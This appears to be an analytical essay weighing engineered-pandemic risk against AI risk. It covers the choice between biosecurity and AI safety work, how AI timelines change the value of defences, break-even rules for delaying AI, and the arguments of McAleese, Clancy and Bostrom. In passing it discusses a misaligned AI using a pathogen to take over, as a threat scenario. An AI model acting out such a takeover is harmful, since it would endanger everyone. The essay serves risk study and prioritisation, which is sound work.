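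As a rough model, suppose the good an extra person does is proportional to the size of a risk and inversely proportional to the number of people already working on it. If the risk is 25% from AI and 2% from biology, a generalist does more good in biosecurity when more than 12.5 times as many people work on AI as on biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie estimates that fewer than 100 people work full-time on strategies that would cover the worst biological catastrophes. With 100, the threshold is 1,250 people working on AI risk. Across Ajeya's ranges, it varies from about 670 to 3,000. For someone who agrees with Thorstad that the evidence for existential biological risk is thin and puts that risk at 0.1%, the threshold would be 25,000.

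The rule is crude because some fields can use new people better than others. Ajeya thinks biosecurity can use them better than AI work can, at least outside technical AI safety, because it offers engineering problems with quick feedback, while people in AI policy often can't tell whether their work is helping. She especially recommends moving into biosecurity to people with a background in engineering or the physical sciences, and says that biological training matters less than they may assume. This keeps the lag short. An experienced manager can be useful within months, which matters a lot if the median AI timeline is 3 years.

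Ajeya's risk figures already account for short AI timelines, so timelines should affect the comparison between AI safety and biosecurity only through the time each project takes. AI safety research has to be ready before dangerous AI arrives. If the median arrival is 3 years away, research that takes 4 years has only a 40% chance of being ready in time. Biological defences finished a year after dangerous AI arrives could still protect people if the hazard stays high.

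Better defences might also help against a misaligned AI that used a pathogen to take over. Ajeya's figure for biology excludes such attacks, so she thinks the comparison somewhat understates the value of biosecurity, though not hugely, because pathogens are only one route to a takeover. Snyder-Beattie suggests that good defences could also deter such an attack by making it less likely to succeed. The pandemic model includes neither the protection against a takeover nor the deterrence.

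A commenter objected that comparing extinction risks leaves out much of the reason to work on AI, including making a good future better and stopping small groups from using AI to seize power. Ajeya agreed that anyone motivated by those goals, and suited to the work, has a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thinks most generalists in the field work on AI takeover or more ordinary misuse, which can fairly be compared with pandemics. She also says biology isn't her field. Snyder-Beattie, the main source of her risk estimate, was trying to recruit people for biosecurity work, though that doesn't make his estimate wrong.

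### Which timelines offer the most leverage?

Forethought argues that before deciding which future to prepare for, people should multiply the probability of each AI arrival date by their leverage, meaning how much good they could do in that case. Its analysis compares the same three dates as its catastrophe estimates: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

The analysis mainly concerns AI takeover. Forethought multiplies the value of a future without takeover by the reduction in takeover risk that someone could achieve. It estimates that this future is worth 30% to 50% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Reducing the risk by 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points in the 2027 case would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1 point in the 2035 case. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage the larger reduction.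 Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new projects have time to grow. For work that improves the future in other ways, Forethought tentatively favours 2045, when the chance of having avoided a takeover is higher.

The contributor to *Broad Timelines* more firmly favors focusing on short timelines. Fewer people are preparing for them, it is easier to plan for a world that still looks like today's, and the contributor thinks riskier worlds usually offer more opportunities to reduce risk. Forethought accepts that neglect matters but points to advantages of later dates, including more money and better understanding. It also says its estimates might have favored a different date if it had made them on another day.

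We can use the same method for pandemics, although these conclusions don't carry over. We treat Forethought's three dates as arrival dates for transformative AI and consider the investment with a 1-year lag and a 20-year lifetime, counted from December 2026.

| Arrival at the end of | Useful years if the benefit is cut off | Baseline-year equivalents if it persists through 3 years of fivefold hazard |
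| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0 | 15 |
| 2035 | 8 | 23 |
| 2045 | 18 | 28 |

If AI's arrival ends the value of a biosecurity investment, all of the expected benefit comes from the later arrival dates. Someone who assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to 2027, 2035 and 2045 gets no expected useful years from 2027, 2.4 from 2035 and 3.6 from 2045. If the investment keeps its value after AI arrives, the 2027 case contributes 7.5 years, more than either of the others, because it is the most likely. Someone with this forecast could therefore reasonably plan for 2045 or for 2027, depending on what they think happens after AI arrives.

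It may also be easier to spend money quickly on biological defence than on AI safety, because buying masks requires factories and warehouses but few new researchers. Snyder-Beattie's offhand estimate is that protecting Norway would cost about $50 million, so a philanthropist might be able to cover a small country without waiting for a research field to grow.

Funders can also save money to spend later. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. If a fund grew by 10% a year, waiting one year would buy 10% more protection, but AI might arrive in the meantime. With a 3-year median, that chance is about 21%, so waiting would reduce the expected benefit before arrival by about 13%. With a 10-year median, the chance is under 7%, and waiting would increase the benefit by about 3%. On this simple view, waiting is better only if the fund's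 growth outweighs the expected loss from AI arriving first, and if the hazard isn't rising. Persistence makes waiting riskier when AI is close, because masks ordered after the hazard has jumped will miss part of the period when they are most needed.

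## What does an extra year without transformative AI cost, and what might it buy?

If transformative AI arrives a year later, the extra pandemic risk is that year's hazard times the chance of no earlier pandemic:

h × e^(−hT)

In the running example, a seventh year of waiting adds 0.29 percentage points to the total risk at the lower rate and 1.36 at the higher one. A 25th year adds less, 0.28 points at the lower rate and 1.04 at the higher one.

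In return, the extra year might give researchers time to make AI safer. But estimates of the danger from AI usually concern existential catastrophe, so they have to be compared with the yearly risk of an existential pandemic, not the yearly risk of one that causes 100,000 deaths.

### The break-even point

Let x be the yearly existential hazard from engineered pandemics, and let a be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe when it arrives. Humanity gets through only if no pandemic ends it during the wait and AI then turns out to be safe. The chance of that is

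e^(−xT) × (1 − a)

Waiting another year lowers the first factor and, if safety research succeeds, raises the second. The wait is worthwhile if it reduces the AI risk by more than x × (1 − a).

The factor (1 − a) appears because a pandemic causes a loss only in futures where AI would have gone well. If AI has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, half of the futures that a pandemic destroys would have been lost anyway, which halves the expected loss from an extra year. The chance that humanity survives until that year cancels out because it reduces the loss and the benefit equally. An earlier timing model that Bostrom summarises gives a similar rule, that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

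The next table applies the rule to existential hazards from earlier sections. The last two columns show how much a year of delay must reduce AI risk, in percentage points, to break even.

| Basis for the hazard | Yearly existential hazard | Break-even if AI risk is 50% | Break-even if AI risk is 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, from Clancy | 0.00016% | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
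| Biosecurity experts, from Clancy | 0.023% | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ord, spread evenly over the century | 0.034% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Ord, if he expected AI after a median of 20 years | 0.12% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Top of the range derived from Ajeya | 0.22% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The highest hazard is more than 1,000 times the lowest. Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. One of his reasons is that the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks themselves. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at this put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the fifth who were worst put it at 7%. He also suspects that the experts are generally pessimistic, because the participants most worried about AI also gave higher chances of disasters unrelated to AI, such as asteroid strikes.

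These are reasonable grounds for leaning towards the lower numbers, but not for relying on 0.00016%. A forecaster can be good at predicting what other people will say and still be wrong about pathogens, and the superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did.

### McAleese's case for delay

McAleese estimates that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He picked a number between the 90% or more he thinks possible without any alignment research and Ord's 10%, which assumes a serious effort to reduce the risk. He guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point.

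McAleese compares this with the state risks, which add only 0.003% a year in total on Ord's figures for natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics. A year of delay therefore removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese concludes that delay would be wise if these were the only other dangers. He also says that humanity could wait 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. But on his numbers AI risk reaches zero after 50 years, so the other 950 would add almost three percentage points of state risk without reducing AI risk any further.

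The 0.003% excludes engineered pandemics because McAleese counts them as a step risk. If Ord's 1 in 30 is instead spread evenly over the century as a yearly hazard, it adds 0.034% a year, more than ten times all the state risks combined. One percentage point is still 27 times the new total of 0.037%. When AI risk is 50%, the existential hazard would have to exceed 2% a year to reverse the conclusion. The 1.5% yearly rate of epidemics in the running example is below that threshold, and only a small share of those epidemics, if any, would end humanity.

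The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on the estimate of one point a year, which is a guess. McAleese expects alignment research to slow down as researchers solve the easier problems, but he also expects more people to join the field and their work to become more relevant as it gets clearer which techniques advanced AI will use. He assumes these effects roughly cancel, so the risk falls by the same amount each year. He also describes the estimate as equivalent to alignment taking about 50 years to solve, but this restates the same guess, since a fall of 50 points at one point a year takes 50 years.

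McAleese argues that an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough, because existential risks differ from each other by several orders of magnitude. That is precise enough for the comparison with 0.003%, but not for engineered pandemics. If his estimate is off by a factor of ten, the benefit of an extra year is 0.1 percentage points, which is close to break-even in the last two rows of the table.

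On his straight line, AI risk is about 46% in December 2026. The next table starts from that figure and shows the total existential risk from AI, engineered pandemics and his state risks for the two waits in the running example.

| AI risk removed per year | 6-year wait, pandemics at 0.034% | 24-year wait, pandemics at 0.034% | 6-year wait, pandemics at 0.22% | 24-year wait, pandemics at 0.22% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
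| 1 point | 40.1% | 22.7% | 40.8% | 26.1% |
| 0.1 points | 45.5% | 44.1% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Nothing | 46.1% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 48.8% |

If each extra year lowers AI risk by one percentage point, the long wait is far safer at either pandemic hazard. If each year lowers it by 0.1 points, which wait is safer depends on the pandemic hazard. If the extra years don't lower it at all, the short wait is safer, but by at most about two points. The long wait therefore has more potential benefit than potential harm, which favours waiting. Suppose each year lowers AI risk by either one point or nothing, and the pandemic hazard is the higher of the two. The long wait then gives the lower total risk as long as the chance of the one-point case is above about one in eight.

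A year of delay could also make AI more dangerous, a possibility the table leaves out. McAleese worries that hardware will keep getting cheaper during the delay, so that more groups can afford to build superintelligence, including some that can't afford safety teams. A war between major powers could also make cooperation harder. In those cases, the extra year would increase both pandemic risk and AI risk.

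On the other hand, one point could be much too low an estimate for a well-timed year. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study and test it. If a year at that stage cut a 40% risk by a quarter, the risk would fall by 10 points, far more than any of these pandemic hazards would add. The pandemic hazard might well be higher by then, as the earlier comparison of early and late pauses showed, but it would have to be more than 50 times higher to outweigh that reduction.

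### When engineered pandemics are a step risk

Under McAleese's classification, delaying AI adds no pandemic risk if the dangerous step in biology would come first anyway, but humanity faces the full 1 in 30 risk if the delay moves AI's arrival from before that step to after it.

Nobody knows when the step will come. If it is equally likely in any year of the century, an extra year has a 1% chance of containing it, and 1% of 1 in 30 is about 0.03%, the same as the yearly hazard. For a short delay, whether we treat the risk as a state risk or a step risk therefore matters only if we have a view about when the step will come.

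McAleese thinks step risks from other technologies are the strongest argument for building superintelligence sooner, because humanity would otherwise have to survive them before facing the risk from AI as well. He adds Ord's estimates for unforeseen dangers and other human-caused ones to the 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and gets about 8%, not far below Ord's 10% for AI.

Bringing AI forward so that it arrives before the biological step also leaves less time for alignment research. With AI risk at 46%, getting AI first avoids about 1.8 percentage points of risk (54% of 3.3). If each year sooner adds one point of AI risk, that justifies bringing AI forward by less than two years. If each year adds only 0.1 points, it justifies up to 18 years. The calculation assumes that AI removes the biological danger soon after it arrives.

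McAleese would rather slow the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, a policy Bostrom named differential technological development. McAleese admits that this takes a lot of international coordination. Biosecurity work can achieve part of it with much less coordination. If better defences halve an existential hazard of 0.22%, waiting a year adds 0.06 points of risk instead of 0.12, with AI risk at 46%. People who want more time for AI safety therefore also have a reason to fund pandemic defences.

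### The case for speed

In a section called "Racing to safety", Clancy argues that faster progress might reduce the danger. He is writing about science as a whole, not AI. If advances in biology first make engineered pandemics easier and later make them manageable, faster science brings both changes forward and shortens the time between them.

Clancy's evidence is that research funding responds quickly when a biological threat becomes obvious. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases received large budget increases during the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, and again in the 2000s because the government feared bioterrorism. The second increase is more encouraging for defense against engineered pandemics, because the money came largely in anticipation of attacks. Clancy also cites the drop in the tournament's yearly rates after 2050.

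The argument works only if the current era lasts long enough for science to end the dangerous period. If that period would run from year 10 to year 30, speeding up science by 10% would move it to about year 9 to year 27, making it almost two years shorter. But if transformative AI ends the danger in year 24 regardless, faster science only makes the period start earlier, and exposure rises from 14 years to about 15. Clancy himself includes the condition that the chance of leaving the current era must not be too high. Someone who expects transformative AI within a decade or two therefore has little reason to speed up biology.

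Racing to AI avoids this difficulty because AI ends the period, but AI is also one of the dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from the claim that technology has put humanity in a uniquely dangerous period, with AI listed among the dangers alongside biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Racing would get humanity past the other dangers sooner but leave it less prepared for AI, the largest danger, which is a good trade only if preparation achieves very little.

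Clancy still favours faster science, but on narrower grounds. He gives a 25% chance that the experts are right about the scale of the danger, a 50% chance that new discoveries are still needed to bring it about, and a 50% chance that faster science can't make us safe sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He calls this precision "a bit of a fiction" and concedes that the losses in that 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in the rest. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals.

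Another argument for speed is that a short delay may become a long one. The 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Biologists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research ended quickly, but Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, planned for three months, became part of a permanent phase-out. According to the essay, the safety benefits of a pause would probably shrink over time while the harms grew, including lost prosperity and medical progress, and perhaps a global police state to enforce the ban.

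Any estimate of a long pause's net effect should include the pandemic risk that accumulates during it. Suppose the first year of a pause reduces AI risk by one percentage point and each later year reduces it by half as much as the year before. If the existential pandemic hazard is 0.22% a year, each year of the pause adds about 0.12 points of risk, so the fourth year roughly breaks even and the fifth increases total risk. A ten-year pause still reduces risk overall, because it removes 2 points of AI risk and adds 1.2 points of pandemic risk. The added risk would cancel the whole gain after about 16 years, or after about a century if the hazard were 0.034% a year.

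The fear of an endless pause is a stronger reason to care about how a pause would end than to oppose a pause of two or three years, unless the short pause would very probably turn into a long one.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom works out when launching superintelligence would be best for the people alive today. In his basic model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before superintelligence, or 40 more years of life on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life even with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages about 42 years, slightly more than 40.

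When Bostrom's model allows for delay, each year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by a fixed proportion, but people keep dying in the meantime. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Valuing future years of life less makes the best launch date later in this basic model, and expecting life to be much better after the launch makes it earlier.

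Engineered pandemics hardly affect these results. Bostrom does warn that AI systems just short of general intelligence could spread the ability to make bioweapons, and he counts this as a reason to keep any pause at that stage short. He doubles the yearly chance of dying from 2.5% to 5% to represent a more dangerous world, but this shortens the best pause only modestly. Pandemics alone would have to kill an expected 200 million people a year to cause that doubling, whereas a 1.5% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million gives an expected 37,500 deaths a year.

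The main reason for his answer is ordinary death, mostly from age and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, which gives anyone alive now a strong reason to hurry. But those deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, so they don't count when the aim is to minimise existential risk.

The two aims can lead to very different dates. Suppose that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year. Bostrom's basic formula then recommends launching after about 9 years, when the risk is still 19%. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and who counts engineered pandemics as the only other danger, would wait about 30 years if the existential pandemic hazard is 0.22% a year, and about 48 years if it is 0.034%. By then the AI risk would be 2% or 0.3%. (These dates assume that the pandemic hazard stays constant for decades, which it probably won't.)

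Many people care about living longer and about humanity continuing after them, and would presumably choose a date between the dates that each concern alone would favor. Bostrom doesn't analyze the view that counts all possible future generations, which he leaves for later work. He also says that his models don't support any particular policy by themselves.

According to *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Bostrom concluded two decades ago that, on a utilitarian view, a delay of more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered existential risk by one percentage point. That conclusion holds only if waiting is otherwise safe. At 0.034% a year, the risk from engineered pandemics alone would offset that reduction in about 30 years.
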